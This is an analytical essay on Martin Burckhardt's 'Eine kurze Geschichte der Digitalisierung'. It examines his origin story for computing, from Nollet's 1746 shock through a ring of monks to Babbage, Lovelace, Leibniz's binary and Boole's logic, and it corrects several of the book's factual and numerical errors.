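# Martin Burckhardt's "Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung" and its account of where computing came from

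## How Burckhardt came to write the book, 1988 to 2018

*Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung* ("A Short History of Digitalization") is an illustrated history of computing for general readers by the German cultural theorist Martin Burckhardt. Penguin Verlag published it in November 2018. Burckhardt begins in 1746, when the French abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet sent an electric shock through a ring of monks, whereas popular accounts of the computer usually begin with calculating machines. He maintains that the internet began that year. The book then moves through Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a programmable mechanical calculator and the electronic computers of the twentieth century to artificial intelligence.

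*Digitalisierung* has two meanings. Literally, as Friedrich explains in *Die Herkunft der digitalen Welt*, it means producing a digital representation of something that existed in analogue form, such as a scan of a letter or a voice recorded as a string of numbers. People mostly use it for the upheaval that computers and networks have brought to every part of life, and Friedrich remarks that they seldom make clear what this includes. Burckhardt intends both meanings. He thinks that a society that learns to turn its things into symbols becomes a different society.

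His other key term is *Geist der Maschine*, the spirit of the machine. *Geist* can mean mind, spirit or ghost, and he enjoys the ambiguity. He uses the term for the ideas and wishes he thinks a machine embodies, as opposed to its hardware. In the first chapter he says he will follow this spirit rather than tell the usual story of heroes such as Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.

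### From the recording studio to the universal machine

Burckhardt, born in Fulda in 1957, is an audio artist, lecturer and theorist, according to Matthes & Seitz Berlin's page for *Above the Sea of Air*, one of his later books. He finished a master's thesis on Dadaism in the early 1980s. Later, after writing a first radio play, he worked with Johannes Schmölling, who had recently left the electronic band Tangerine Dream, in a recording studio full of samplers, sequencers and rhythm machines. Hopkins Stanley, who translates Burckhardt into English and wrote the introduction to his *In the Working Memory*, reports that this equipment first led him to ask what a computer was. The question makes sense because a sampler turns a sound into numbers, which a musician can then change in ways that are impossible on the original instrument.

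In those years he also made hour-long radio features, including one on artificial intelligence and one on medieval cathedrals, a subject that stayed with him. In 1988 he published his first essay on the computer, "Digitale Metaphysik" ("Digital Metaphysics"), in the journal *Merkur*. Stanley finds most of Burckhardt's later themes already in the essay, above all the computer's effect on how people think, speak and understand themselves.

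The next essay, "Im Arbeitsspeicher" (1990), is the one that best explains the 2018 book. Stanley and Burckhardt later translated it as "In the Working Memory". An editor asked Burckhardt for a text on the rationalization of intellectual work, and told him that the professors he had asked first lacked the courage to write it. The title is a pun on *Arbeitsspeicher*, the ordinary German word for a computer's main memory, whose parts mean "work" and "store".

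Burckhardt begins by observing that nobody seems to know what the computer is for. It can be a typewriter, a calculator, a pencil or a database, but it isn't limited to any of these uses. He thinks this is because everything that runs on a computer comes down to binary code, sequences of 0s and 1s, so the machine has no fixed purpose. He compares it to money, since a computer can become any tool that can be written in its code, much as money can be exchanged for any commodity. He calls it a universal machine and describes it as a workshop in which other machines can appear, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

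The word processor is his simplest example. The letter on the screen is a description of a letter on a description of a sheet of paper. The typewriter, once a mechanical object, is now a list of instructions. The program corrects a spelling mistake by comparing one chain of zeros and ones with another and swapping them, without understanding anything about words.

A second example comes from frozen food. Food chemists break the taste of chicken down into its acids and esters and record the pattern with a computerized spectrogram. They can then produce the taste without a chicken. More important for Burckhardt, they can also alter the pattern or combine it with others to create tastes that no animal ever had. Coding an object therefore makes many variants of it possible, and the original becomes one variant among them.

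This is still a good description of what people do with computers, and it was perceptive for 1990. As an explanation, though, it conflates two things. Binary code makes things uniform, so one memory can hold a letter, a voice and a building plan. The same machine can act as a typewriter and then as a tax adviser because it can follow whatever program someone writes for it, and that ability does not depend on binary code. Babbage designed his Analytical Engine, a programmable calculator he never built, to use decimal digits. ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, also used decimal digits.

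In 1990 Burckhardt applied "universal" only to things that survive conversion into code. He was less careful in 2021, when he said in *Alien Logic*, a lecture in Vienna, that the universal machine could accomplish anything imaginable. That is false, because Alan Turing, the British mathematician who first described a universal computing machine in 1936, showed in the same paper that no program can solve certain precisely stated problems.

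### Two books on the machine before this one

In 1999 Burckhardt published *Vom Geist der Maschine* ("On the Spirit of the Machine"), a history of cultural upheavals that IxTheo lists at 409 pages. The key term of the 2018 book is therefore nearly twenty years older than the book, and so is its opening. In *Post Mortem II*, a recorded conversation about the early chapters of the 2018 book, Stanley and Burckhardt point readers to chapter 7 of the 1999 volume, where Burckhardt had already written about Nollet's experiments with the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge and releases it as a shock.

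The Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz then released *Philosophie der Maschine* ("Philosophy of the Machine") in 2018, though some bibliographies date it to 2017. Preisker and Raskin (2019) give 2018 in their *Rezension zu Thomas Patrick Pringle, Gertrud Koch, Bernard Stiegler*, which also covers Burckhardt's book, and the retailer Galaxus lists the release date as 9 January 2018. The release so early in January may explain the confusion. The philosophical treatise and the popular history came out ten months apart.

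In the treatise, Burckhardt asks what kind of machine people needed before they could philosophize at all, reversing the philosophers' usual question of what to think about machines, according to *KI Kollektion 2018* (2018), the Frankfurter Buchmesse's selection of titles on artificial intelligence. One answer, which he spelled out in the Vienna lecture, is the alphabet. He holds that notions such as identity, causality and logic make sense only to people who have an alphabetic script and have stopped noticing it. He calls the alphabet a machine because he takes a machine to be an intellectual concept first and a device second. The Greeks, he points out, spoke of a *mechané* long before they tied the term to any physical object.

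He also thinks the computer had a predecessor, the geared automaton of the Middle Ages. The same wheelwork ground corn, moved figures on cathedral fronts and, in the mechanical clock, marked a town's working hours. His earlier work explains why he brings up cathedrals and angels when he writes about microchips in the short history.

### What the foreword claims

The foreword to the 2018 book is barely three small pages long, but it contains a whole theory. Burckhardt begins by writing that when people are asked where the computer comes from, they say "from the calculating machine" or fall into an embarrassed silence. Programmers, he adds, often know no more about its origins than the people who buy it, even though their job is to control the machine or even give it "intelligence".

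He argues that this ignorance has split the public into those who hail the machine as a heavenly Jerusalem and those who damn it as an abyss, and that their religious quarrel has little to do with reality. A few years earlier, people could still treat the digital world as a kind of second life, but now, he writes, they hang in the net whether they like it or not.

Burckhardt offers no evidence that ignorance of history causes the quarrel, and his own later conversation with Stanley includes a counterexample. The two mention Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, as a leading figure who conjures up the collapse of civilization. Hinton clearly knows how the machines work and where their methods came from. Stanley and Burckhardt treat such warnings as an embarrassment of thought, and reply that people easily overlook that the computer's intellectual roots go back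 to the eighteenth century. But someone who knows this history can still fear what a machine may do next year. The history may calm a reader who fears the computer as something alien, but it cannot settle whether a particular system is dangerous.

The short answer that Burckhardt mocks is not wrong. Babbage's engine was a calculating machine, and the publisher, in its description, credits Babbage with laying the foundation for the modern computer. But the short answer leaves out why anyone wanted such a machine, which Burckhardt means to explain.

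He then claims that digitalization is a *Menschheitsprojekt*, a project of humankind, rather than a doom that a higher power has set in motion. The rest of the foreword builds on this claim. People struggle with stubborn matter when they deal with nature, he says, but in the digital world the only limits on thought are its own capacity, a lack of imagination, and ignorance of the rules and languages that apply there.

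This claim goes too far. Chips need factories and electricity, and imagination cannot solve the problems Turing proved unsolvable. About ten pages later, Burckhardt attributes the growing speed of computers to the number of transistors that manufacturers can print on a chip, which is a struggle with matter. The claim is more plausible for software, where programmers can often create a new kind of object by defining it.

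Burckhardt thinks the greatest error is to see the computer as a tool that one can have "im Griff" (in one's grip), like a hammer. He describes it as an architecture that spans society, a cathedral of the mind that has taken shape over several centuries. He promises that readers who follow its history will stop seeing digitalization as a cold demon, because human imagination sets its limits.

### A human project that nobody controls

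On a first reading, Burckhardt seems to contradict himself. He says that people made all this and that only their imagination limits it, yet also that they cannot get a grip on it. If they cannot, it is unclear how much comfort there is in having made it.

The two statements are compatible because people can make something without controlling it. Every word of German comes from people, yet no speaker can decide what a word will mean next year. Burckhardt makes the same point with the cathedral. In his 1990 essay, he compared large computer programs to medieval cathedrals because generations of programmers work on them, and each can alter what an earlier one wrote, until the individual's share disappears into the whole. On this reading, the foreword rejects both the fatalist's belief that a higher power is at work and the confident user's belief that the computer is a better hammer, since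 that user is inside something much older and larger than his own purposes.

Burckhardt's 2021 lecture supports this. "You're in it, but you can't control it," he said of the universal machine, which he pictured as a space where something always remains out of sight and the future stays open. He said people forget that they built it because a group finds its own rules easier to obey when it believes they came from above, so the makers of the first cast-metal gods treated their craft as a gift from a higher authority. Worshipping the computer and demonizing it would then be the same mistake, since in both cases people take their own work for something that descended on them.

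The word "project" is still awkward, because a project has an aim and somebody who pursues it. Cathedrals had bishops and master builders, but in Burckhardt's account nobody was in charge of digitalization, and most of those who contributed had no idea what they were contributing to. "Human product" would have been safer. The closing line about imagination is also hard to reconcile with the cathedral comparison, because people who inherit a building are constrained by its walls. By 2021 he was putting more emphasis on constraint and calling the universal machine a "collective destiny", an odd phrase given that he had told readers three years earlier that digitalization was no doom. Presumably the difference is that humans made this destiny, but the idea is still gloomier than the one in the short history.

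### A crash course for 20 euros

*Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung* (Burckhardt, 2018) is a small hardback of 256 pages with 107 colour illustrations. The imprint credits the illustrations to Burckhardt, who worked from public-domain images and also supplied the idea for the cover. The seventeen chapters average about thirteen pages. The longest, at twenty-two, is "Alles und Nichts" ("Everything and Nothing"), which is also the title of his 2015 book with Dirk Höfer. An epilogue is set in 2046, and its subtitle is a question about whether he dreamed it.

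Burckhardt dedicates the book to Johannes, "when he is big enough", and the first chapter opens with a child who asks a parent about living through the Stone Age. The tone suits that opening, as he interrupts himself, admits that his thesis sounds crazy and asks the reader for patience. In Vienna he said that his whole inquiry had begun with a child's question about what a computer is.

Penguin's advertising text is bolder than the foreword. The publisher promises a "crash course" in the intellectual history of the machine, says that human wishes and longings, rather than mathematics, drive digitalization, and tells readers that they would not be surfing the internet without Nollet's discovery. It also invites them to think of the computer as a *Gesellschaftsspiel*, or parlour game. The word combines the German for "society" and "game", so the pun expresses Burckhardt's idea that the machine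 and the society around it belong together.

Horchert (2019), in *Netz aus Paralleluniversen*, a review for the foreign-policy magazine *Internationale Politik*, traces part of the book to a series that Burckhardt wrote for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* under the title "Computerweltenschöpfer", or "creators of computer worlds". She doesn't date the series or say which chapters grew out of it. Burckhardt promises at the outset to follow the spirit of the machine instead of the heroes, yet Horchert found many remarkable individuals in the book, from Ada Lovelace and Herman Hollerith to Steve Jobs. The series title helps explain this, since a newspaper series about creators would naturally produce portraits. Burckhardt's theory of the anonymous cathedral, which he had been working out since 1990, thus reached the general public through portraits of its builders.

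## From electrified monks to Babbage's engine, 1746 to the 1840s

Burckhardt begins in a field in northern France. Six hundred monks form a circle about 600 metres across, with iron wires linking each man to the next. One of the group, the abbé Nollet, touches the metal pin of a charged glass vessel, and all the monks jerk at once.

In Burckhardt's telling, Nollet wanted to know how fast electricity moves. People thought of it as a fine fluid and expected it to rush round the ring, so the monks should have twitched one after another, like football fans in a stadium wave. But nobody could see any delay. Burckhardt concludes that the electricity was everywhere the moment it left the bottle, which disturbed people who believed that only God was everywhere. He then goes back to the experiments that made this one possible.

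### Gray's thread and the jar from Leyden

Stephen Gray, an English dyer and amateur astronomer, rubbed a glass tube until it attracted goose down. He found that the tube's cork attracted feathers too. As Burckhardt tells it, Gray then tied hemp strings to the cork to see how far the attraction would travel, and called them "lines of communication".

Histories of electricity support Burckhardt's outline but not the materials he names. He writes that wood did not respond to the force, and that in 1729 Gray covered a long distance with copper wire wrapped in silk. According to the article *Electricity* in the 1778 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, Gray pushed a stalk of fir into the cork, fixed an ivory ball to the end of the stalk and found that the ball attracted strongly. His long line was packthread, a hemp twine, and the silk held it up rather than covering it.

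The silk led Gray to his main discovery. *A history of electric telegraphy to the Year 1837* (2018), the online text of a Victorian work by J. J. Fahie, describes the steps. Gray first hung his line from more packthread, and the electricity escaped through the supports into a wooden beam. His friend Wheeler suggested silk because it was thinner, and on 2 July 1729 the silk-supported line carried electricity 80 feet. When the silk broke under a longer line, the two men tried brass wire, which was thinner still, and all the electricity escaped. They realized that the material made the difference, not the thickness, because some substances conduct electricity and others block it. They sent electricity through 765 feet of packthread that month and 886 feet of wire a year later.

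Burckhardt makes a similar slip about Gray's most famous demonstration, in which a suspended boy attracted scraps of brass with his fingertips. He attributes the effect to a non-conducting wooden frame, but according to Connor's *Volts from the Blue*, an essay on how people have imagined electricity, the boys hung from silk cords.

Gray's tube could lift a feather, but making a crowd jump took the Leyden jar, which Ewald von Kleist in Pomerania and experimenters in Leyden discovered separately in 1745 and 1746. University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars* explains that the jar is a capacitor, with the glass as its insulating layer. At first, water formed the inner coating and the experimenter's hand the outer one. Charge in the water attracts opposite charge to the outside of the glass, and the two hold each other in place until something connects them. A person can connect them by gripping the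 jar with one hand and touching its wire with the other. A chain of people can do the same if the first holds the jar and the last touches the wire, and the discharge then passes through them all.

### How many monks?

Needham's *Extract of a Letter from Mr. Turbervill Needham to Martin Folkes, Esq*, written in Paris the same summer, on 4 July 1746, places the experiment at the city's Carthusian convent. The whole community formed a line of 900 toises, about 1,750 metres, with iron wires between the men, and everyone "gave a sudden Spring" at the same instant, so Burckhardt's circle is nearly the right size. Needham doesn't say how many monks took part or who ran the experiment, but he credits Nollet with giving a similar shock to 180 royal guards in front of the king.

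Later writers fill both gaps, but they disagree. ETHW's *Nollet Electrifies Royal Guard*, a page on an engineering-history wiki, says Nollet shocked the guards in April and the monks soon afterwards, and mentions 700 monks. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 200 literally electrified monks in the service of science* gives 200 monks and reverses the order, with the king asking for the soldiers after hearing about the monks. Burckhardt, like ETHW, puts the soldiers first.

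Textbook writers also changed the number of guards. *L’illustration au service de la vulgarisation* (Khantine-Langlois, 2020) traces the story through French schoolbooks and popular science, where the 180 men become 300 in one manual and an entire regiment in another. Burckhardt's figure of 600 monks looks like a similar exaggeration, since none of these accounts supports it. His argument holds despite the error because it depends on the length of the circuit, which would have been the same with 200 monks and more wire between them.

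### Why the internet begins here

Burckhardt points out that the monks both conducted the electricity and showed, by twitching, where it had arrived. Because it seemed to reach them all at once, it had, in his phrase, removed distance. People who travelled by horse and coach could now ask whether pressing a finger might set something off many kilometres away. When Burckhardt says that the internet entered the world in 1746, he is dating this idea, and he knows that no network existed then.

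Gray's experiments are an earlier candidate. Fahie finds all the essentials of a telegraph in them: an insulated line, rubbed glass as the source of electricity, a feather as the indicator and the earth as the return path. Burckhardt calls Nollet's experiment with the monks a radical extension of Gray's work, but says Nollet was the first to make speed central. That is a fair reason to prefer 1746, though the choice of date then depends on how much importance one gives to speed.

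Long before either man, people had also used beacon fires to send signals between hills without noticeable delay. Electricity differed because it acted on bodies at the far end, and its path did not have to be straight or clear. Le Monnier, in *Extract of a Memoir concerning the Communication of Electricity*, told the Paris academy in November 1746 that a shock had passed through 2,000 toises of wire, nearly four kilometres, over hedges and newly ploughed ground. So the claim holds if it is about acting at a distance rather than sending news.

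The advertising text for Burckhardt's book presents Nollet's discovery as a cause of today's internet, which is much harder to believe. Two groups had found the jar independently, and le Monnier was sending shocks through long wires in the same city that year. If Nollet hadn't made the discovery, somebody else very probably would have within months.

Standage connected the monks with the internet before Burckhardt did. His 1998 popular history of the telegraph, *The Victorian Internet*, begins with the same experiment. Standage then turns to the telegraph, whereas Burckhardt jumps straight to the microchip.

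### What the monks could measure

The experiment could only set a lower limit on the shock's speed. A circle 600 metres across is about 1,885 metres round. Burckhardt says that people can take in hardly more than 30 images a second. At that rate, an observer would miss any delay shorter than a thirtieth of a second, so he could conclude only that the shock had travelled faster than about 57 kilometres a second, which is less than a five-thousandth of the speed of light. The limit he could actually set would be lower still, because muscles take some hundredths of a second to respond and do not all respond equally fast.

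Le Monnier drew a more careful conclusion. He sent a shock through 950 toises (about 1,850 metres) of iron wire and noticed less than a quarter of a second between the contact at one end and the jolt in his arms at the other. He inferred a speed at least thirty times that of sound, though his own figures give about twenty-two times. He said the true speed was still too great to determine exactly, but he did not claim that electricity is everywhere at once.

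Burckhardt compares the speed of the shock with that of an angel. Medieval theologians, he writes, supposed that an angel flying the 978 kilometres from Barcelona to Milan in a downpour would meet hardly more than two raindrops. If the trip took one second, as Burckhardt assumes, the angel would be about seventeen times faster than the minimum speed the monks could establish for electricity.

After the angel, Burckhardt poses a riddle about how long a charged particle takes to get from one transistor to the next on a chip of 1961, if they are 0.15 micrometres apart. His answer is a hundred-thousandth of 299 billionths of a second, or about 3,000 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Light would need about half a femtosecond, so his figure is some 6,000 times too long.

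The error comes from two mistakes. Light crosses a metre in 1/299,792,458 of a second, or about 3.3 billionths of a second, but Burckhardt reads the fraction as 299 billionths. He then takes 0.15 micrometres to be a hundred-thousandth of a metre, when it is closer to a seven-millionth. The date also looks wrong, since Intel's first microprocessor, ten years later, had features about 10 micrometres wide, and manufacturers reached 0.15 micrometres only around 2000. Charged particles also never reach the speed of light. In a wire they drift slowly, while changes in the electric field that pushes them travel fast.

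The correct figure would have better supported his point that the delay is too short to notice. He uses this point to explain *Echtzeit*, or real time. He says people call two events simultaneous when their senses cannot separate them, though he admits this is not strictly true in physics. Engineers, however, call a system real-time if it must respond before a deadline, which may be a thousandth of a second for an airbag or several seconds for a boiler. Burckhardt's version describes what using a computer feels like but leaves out the engineer's guarantee that the system will respond in time.

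Burckhardt's boldest claim is that Nollet anticipated the question behind the theory of relativity. Nollet and Einstein did both ask about events that seem simultaneous in different places. But Einstein began from the principle that light has the same speed for every observer, and concluded that observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time. Nothing in Nollet's experiment with the circle of monks bears on that. Burckhardt concludes from the experiment that the electric force overcame distance altogether, which is close to the opposite of relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Nollet was asking how fast electricity travels. Ole Rømer had asked the same about light seventy years earlier, when he used the moons of Jupiter to show that it takes time to arrive.

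### Mesmer's tub and Galvani's frogs

In the second chapter, Burckhardt discusses electricity in medicine. He says people took it for a life force because experimenters had used shocks to kill sparrows and rabbits and bring them back to life. Needham describes a less miraculous trial of this kind by Nollet, in which a sparrow and a chaffinch fell motionless and recovered after a few minutes, but a second shock killed the sparrow.

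Burckhardt presents Franz Anton Mesmer as the master of the new energy. Mesmer, a forester's son, had grown rich in Vienna and moved to Paris in 1778 after several scandals. He filled a wooden tub with water and iron filings and fitted it with up to twenty metal handles. Patients pressed the ailing part of the body against a handle, attached themselves to the tub with a cord and held hands to close an "electric circle". When Mesmer entered the darkened room and stared at or touched them, they laughed hysterically, convulsed or felt sick.

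Burckhardt has no doubt that the tub copied the Leyden jar, though he calls the tub medically useless. He is interested in how the cure turned into politics. If a sick body needed convulsions to clear its blockages, perhaps a decadent society did too, and Mesmer's followers began to give seditious speeches. Connor finds the same image outside Mesmer's circle, in a poem by Erasmus Darwin in which revolution spreads as "man electrised man".

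Burckhardt's account of Mesmer omits the official inquiry of 1784, in which Benjamin Franklin took part. The commissioners concluded that Mesmer's healing fluid did not exist. This finding would have strongly supported Burckhardt's view that wishes drive technology, because it meant that the bodies of people in Mesmer's circle reacted together although no physical force passed between them.

Luigi Galvani noticed that a dead frog's legs twitched when a scalpel touched them near an electrical machine. He then hung frogs' legs from his balcony in a thunderstorm, and later fixed them with brass clamps and touched the nerve with copper. Burckhardt explains that Galvani had unknowingly closed an electric circuit, in which the metals carried the current, the salt water in the leg served as the electrolyte, and the muscle showed that current was flowing. Galvani believed he had proved that animal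 electricity existed.

The current came from the contact of two *different* metals with the salt water. Alessandro Volta worked out that the metals mattered and in 1800 built the first battery from stacked pairs of them. A Leyden jar releases its charge in a single burst, whereas a battery supplies a steady current that an operator can switch on and off. The electric telegraph depended on that current far more than on Nollet's work.

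### A shock is not a symbol

At the end of the first chapter, Burckhardt says there is no difference between the monks and the transistors on a chip, and speaks of Nollet's "human processor". The comparison holds for speed but for almost nothing else. In a transistor, a small signal at one terminal determines whether current flows between the other two, so one transistor can control the next, which is how computers do logic. A monk in the circle only conducts the current and jumps, without controlling anything.

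The circle also lacks discrete symbols, which a digital system needs. Nobody in 1746 had agreed that a twitch stood for 1 and stillness for 0, or that either stood for anything. The shock itself was an analogue quantity. As Needham warned, it ranged from a mild jolt to one that numbed the arms for a day or two, depending on how long the operator had charged the jar.

Electricity could carry symbols once people agreed on a code. In Göttingen in 1833, Carl Friedrich Gauss and Wilhelm Weber ran a wire between the observatory and the physics laboratory and spelled out words by making a magnet swing left or right. If we place the internet's birth before the computer, their line is a better candidate than Nollet's circle because it was fast and also carried symbols.

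### Jacquard's cards

The silk trade had meanwhile begun to control machinery with symbols, without electricity. The publisher's description of Burckhardt's book names Joseph-Marie Jacquard, the inventor of the "automated loom", as the next figure after Nollet. Jacquard introduced his mechanism in Lyon in the first years of the nineteenth century. Others had already controlled looms with punched paper and cards, and he combined their ideas in a device that weavers could use every day.

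To weave a pattern, someone has to raise certain lengthwise threads before each pass of the shuttle and leave the rest down. On older looms an assistant did this by pulling cords. Jacquard used a chain of stiff cards, one for each pass. The loom presses each card in turn against a bank of needles. Each needle controls a hook that can lift threads. Where the card has a hole, the needle slips through, the hook stays in place, and a rising bar lifts the hook and its threads. Where the card is solid, it pushes the needle back and tips the hook off the bar, so its threads stay down.

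Each place on a card therefore either has a hole or doesn't. The pattern is separate from the machine, so a weaver can change the cloth by changing the cards. But the loom can't calculate or select its next card based on what it has just woven.

### Babbage's engine and Lovelace's notes

Charles Babbage adopted the cards and added both abilities in his design for the Analytical Engine. He began the design in 1834, after years of work on a simpler machine for producing mathematical tables. He divided the engine into a store, which held numbers on columns of toothed wheels, and a mill, which did the arithmetic. Modern computers separate memory and processor in much the same way.

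Suppose the engine has to multiply two numbers and add a third. All three are on columns in the store. One set of cards selects the columns, and another sets the operation for the mill. The engine carries the first two numbers to the mill, which multiplies them, and puts the product on a free column. Following further cards, it brings the product and the third number to the mill, adds them and puts the answer on the column the cards specify. Babbage also planned for the engine to wind the cards backwards or forwards depending on a result, for instance when a number fell below zero. Unlike any loom, this would let it repeat a series of steps until some condition held.

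Each of the engine's decimal wheels had ten positions, and Babbage designed locks to keep a wheel from resting between two of them. The engine was therefore digital but not binary. Babbage began it more than a decade before George Boole published his algebra of 0 and 1.

Ada Lovelace explained the engine to the public in 1843 by translating a French article on it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and adding notes more than twice as long. In the first note, she argued that the engine could work on things other than numbers if people could express the relations between them as operations. For example, it might compose elaborate music if people could express the relations between pitches this way, whereas Babbage had thought mainly of mathematics. Her argument comes closer than anything else written about the engine at the time to Burckhardt's idea of a machine with no fixed purpose.

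The last note gives step-by-step instructions for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics, on the engine. Many people call them the first computer program and Lovelace the first programmer. Babbage had drafted shorter programs several years earlier, and he later recalled working out the algebra for this one, in which she caught a serious mistake. The first note is stronger evidence of her originality. She also wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

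The publisher calls Babbage the founder of today's computer. This is reasonable as a description of his design, which had a memory, a processor, a program on cards and conditional steps, but it is doubtful as history. Babbage built only trial pieces before he died in 1871, and nobody has yet completed the whole engine. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I of 1944, liked to present himself as Babbage's successor, but his machine at first lacked the conditional steps Babbage had planned, which suggests that Aiken had not studied the design closely. In Berlin in the 1930s, Konrad Zuse designed a machine with a separate memory and arithmetic unit without knowing of Babbage's work, and made it binary from the start.

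## Leibniz, Boole and the meaning of zero and one

Zuse's binary machine used a way of writing numbers that was more than 250 years old. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher who also invented a form of calculus, worked it out in the late 1670s. According to Weckend's *Leibniz and the Mechanization of Thought* (2026), by March 1679 he had drafted methods for converting decimal numbers into binary and for mechanizing binary sums.

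### Thirteen in two symbols

In decimal notation each place is worth ten times the place to its right, so 13 means one ten and three ones. In binary each place is worth twice the place to its right, so the places, from right to left, are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Thirteen is made up of one eight, one four, no two and one one, so its binary form is 1101.

Binary addition works like decimal addition, except that you carry at two instead of ten. One plus one gives 0 and carries 1, so adding 1 to 1101 (thirteen) gives 1110 (fourteen). The rules are very short, but numbers take more digits to write.

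People knew before Leibniz that two symbols were enough for messages. In a 1623 passage that The Marginalian (2012) reproduces, Francis Bacon pointed out that two letters in five places give 32 combinations, enough for an alphabet. Leibniz could calculate with two symbols, which Bacon wanted only for sending words.

For almost twenty years Leibniz told few people about his binary system because he saw little use for it. According to *In the Beginning Was Binary*, a short essay on the invention, he changed his mind when he found a religious meaning in it. He took 1 to stand for God and 0 for nothing, and thought God had made all things out of nothing in the same way that all numbers come from 1 and 0. This closely fitted his philosophy, which held that created things get their perfections, such as power and wisdom, from God, and that these perfections are limited because created things also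 come from nothing.

Leibniz sketched a medal with a table of binary numbers under rays of light falling on dark water. He also wrote to Jesuit missionaries in China, hoping the comparison would help them win converts. One of them, Joachim Bouvet, replied that he had seen something like it in the *Yijing*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Each of its 64 figures has six lines, broken or unbroken. If a broken line is 0 and an unbroken one is 1, the figures run through the numbers from 0 to 63. Leibniz was so pleased that he wrote a paper on binary within a week. But Bouvet was wrong, because the Chinese had not used the figures as numbers.

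Historians disagree about how much this mattered for computers. The essay on the invention credits the two religious and Chinese ideas with keeping binary from obscurity until engineers needed it. Weckend says that Leibniz's ideas never directly influenced today's computing, because most of his work on binary lay unread among his papers. Her view is easier to support. The notation is simple enough to be invented more than once, and the English mathematician Thomas Harriot had written binary numbers in his private papers decades before Leibniz. Leibniz's reputation as an ancestor of the computer is also partly a later creation. Jonathan Gray's *Let us Calculate!* (2016) describes how workmen mending a roof in Göttingen found one of his calculating machines in an attic in 1879, and how textbooks and the computer industry then wrote him into their history.

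Leibniz does not appear in the foreword of the short history, in its first chapter or the opening of its second, in the chapter titles, or in the publisher's description. Horchert does not list him among the book's characters, and Burckhardt explains zero and one without him in his Vienna lecture. The 2015 book has a section called "Die beste aller Welten" ("The Best of All Worlds"), which echoes Leibniz's most famous phrase, but that phrase has been a catchword since Voltaire mocked it. Leibniz found God in the number 1, which would suit Burckhardt's interest in the theology inside machines, but these sources give no grounds for crediting Burckhardt with a view of Leibniz's arithmetic. Burckhardt names George Boole instead.

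### Selecting the white things twice

Boole, a shoemaker's son, taught himself advanced mathematics while running a small school in Lincoln. He published his algebra of logic in 1847 and revised it in *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, he began by treating a word such as "red" as an operation that selects the red things from a collection.

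Boole wrote successive selections as multiplication. If *x* means "select the white things" and *y* means "select the sheep", then *xy* selects the white sheep. The order makes no difference, so *xy* = *yx*, as with ordinary numbers.

Selecting the white things a second time changes nothing, because everything left was already white. If *x* stands for selecting the white things, then *xx* = *x*, or *x*² = *x*. Most numbers don't satisfy this equation. For example, 3 × 3 is not 3. Moving everything to one side gives *x*² − *x* = 0, or *x*(*x* − 1) = 0, and a product of numbers is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so *x* must be 0 or 1.

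As selections, 1 takes everything and 0 takes nothing, because multiplying a collection by 1 leaves it unchanged and multiplying it by 0 leaves it empty. In 1847 Boole let 1 stand for every conceivable class of objects, and in 1854 he narrowed it to everything under discussion, which could be as little as the animals on one farm. If *x* selects the white things, 1 − *x* selects the things that are not white. Selecting what is both white and not white gives *x*(1 − *x*), or *x* − *x*², which is 0 because selecting the white things twice is the same as selecting them once. Boole had expressed in algebra the old principle that nothing can both have and lack a quality.

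Longer arguments work the same way. "All Greeks are human" means that selecting the humans from among the Greeks leaves all the Greeks, or *g* = *gh*. "All humans are mortal" becomes *h* = *hm*. The conclusion then follows by algebra, without considering what the letters stand for. Replacing *h* in the first equation by *hm* gives *g* = *ghm*. Since *gh* = *g*, this shortens to *g* = *gm*, which means that all Greeks are mortal.

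In Boole's algebra, the class of white things is neither everything (1) nor nothing (0), but the answer to whether a single object belongs to it is always 1 or 0. For a white cup, a white plate, a black hat and a white glove, the answers are 1101, which is also how Leibniz wrote thirteen. Multiplying 1101 by itself in Boole's way, place by place, gives 1101 again, while multiplying it in Leibniz's way gives 10101001, or 169. The results differ because Leibniz's digits together represent a quantity, whereas each of Boole's answers a separate yes-or-no question.

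Leibniz and Boole also differ on addition. For Leibniz, 1 + 1 is 10. Boole added two classes only if they had no members in common, so for him 1 + 1 had no meaning. In modern Boolean algebra, where plus means "or", 1 + 1 is 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons introduced that version in 1864, and Boole rejected it in their letters. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the word "Boolean" when describing Boole's own work.

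### The formula of the digital world

Burckhardt and Höfer's *Alles und Nichts* (2015) shares its title with the short history's longest chapter. The book opens with a section on "Boole and the formula", according to Schweitzer Online's contents list. The chapter probably deals with Boole too, but the reading of him that follows comes from the 2015 book and from Burckhardt's Vienna lecture, which refers to the book.

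Burckhardt told his audience that Boole had asked what zero and one have in common, and found that each gives itself again when multiplied by itself. The formula is *x* = *x*ⁿ, which Burckhardt translated into everyday language as "I am a population of myself". He said that a person cannot be that, but a digitized object can multiply at the speed of light. The publisher's summary of *All and Nothing*, the English edition of Burckhardt and Höfer's book, compares information to the Hydra, which grew two heads for each one that a hero cut off, and says that God the programmer has replaced God the clockmaker. The book rewrites the opening of St John's Gospel, putting the Zero in place of the Word and calling God the One, an idea close to the one behind Leibniz's medal.

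The exponent *n* in Burckhardt's formula comes from Boole, who stated the law as *x*ⁿ = *x* in 1847 and replaced it with *x*² = *x* in 1854. The publisher's summary gives the 1847 formula with the 1854 date.

The change matters because an equation with a higher power can have more solutions. Anything that satisfies *x*² = *x* also satisfies *x*³ = *x*, since multiplying by *x* again changes nothing, but the reverse is not true. The cube of −1 is −1, so −1 satisfies *x*³ = *x*, but its square is 1. If *x*ⁿ = *x* only has to hold for some *n*, it may therefore allow a third value, which is neither all nor nothing. If it has to hold for every *n* from two upwards, it includes *x*² = *x* and adds nothing to it. Boole considered the cubic equation in a footnote in *The Laws of Thought* and dismissed it because −1 does not select anything.

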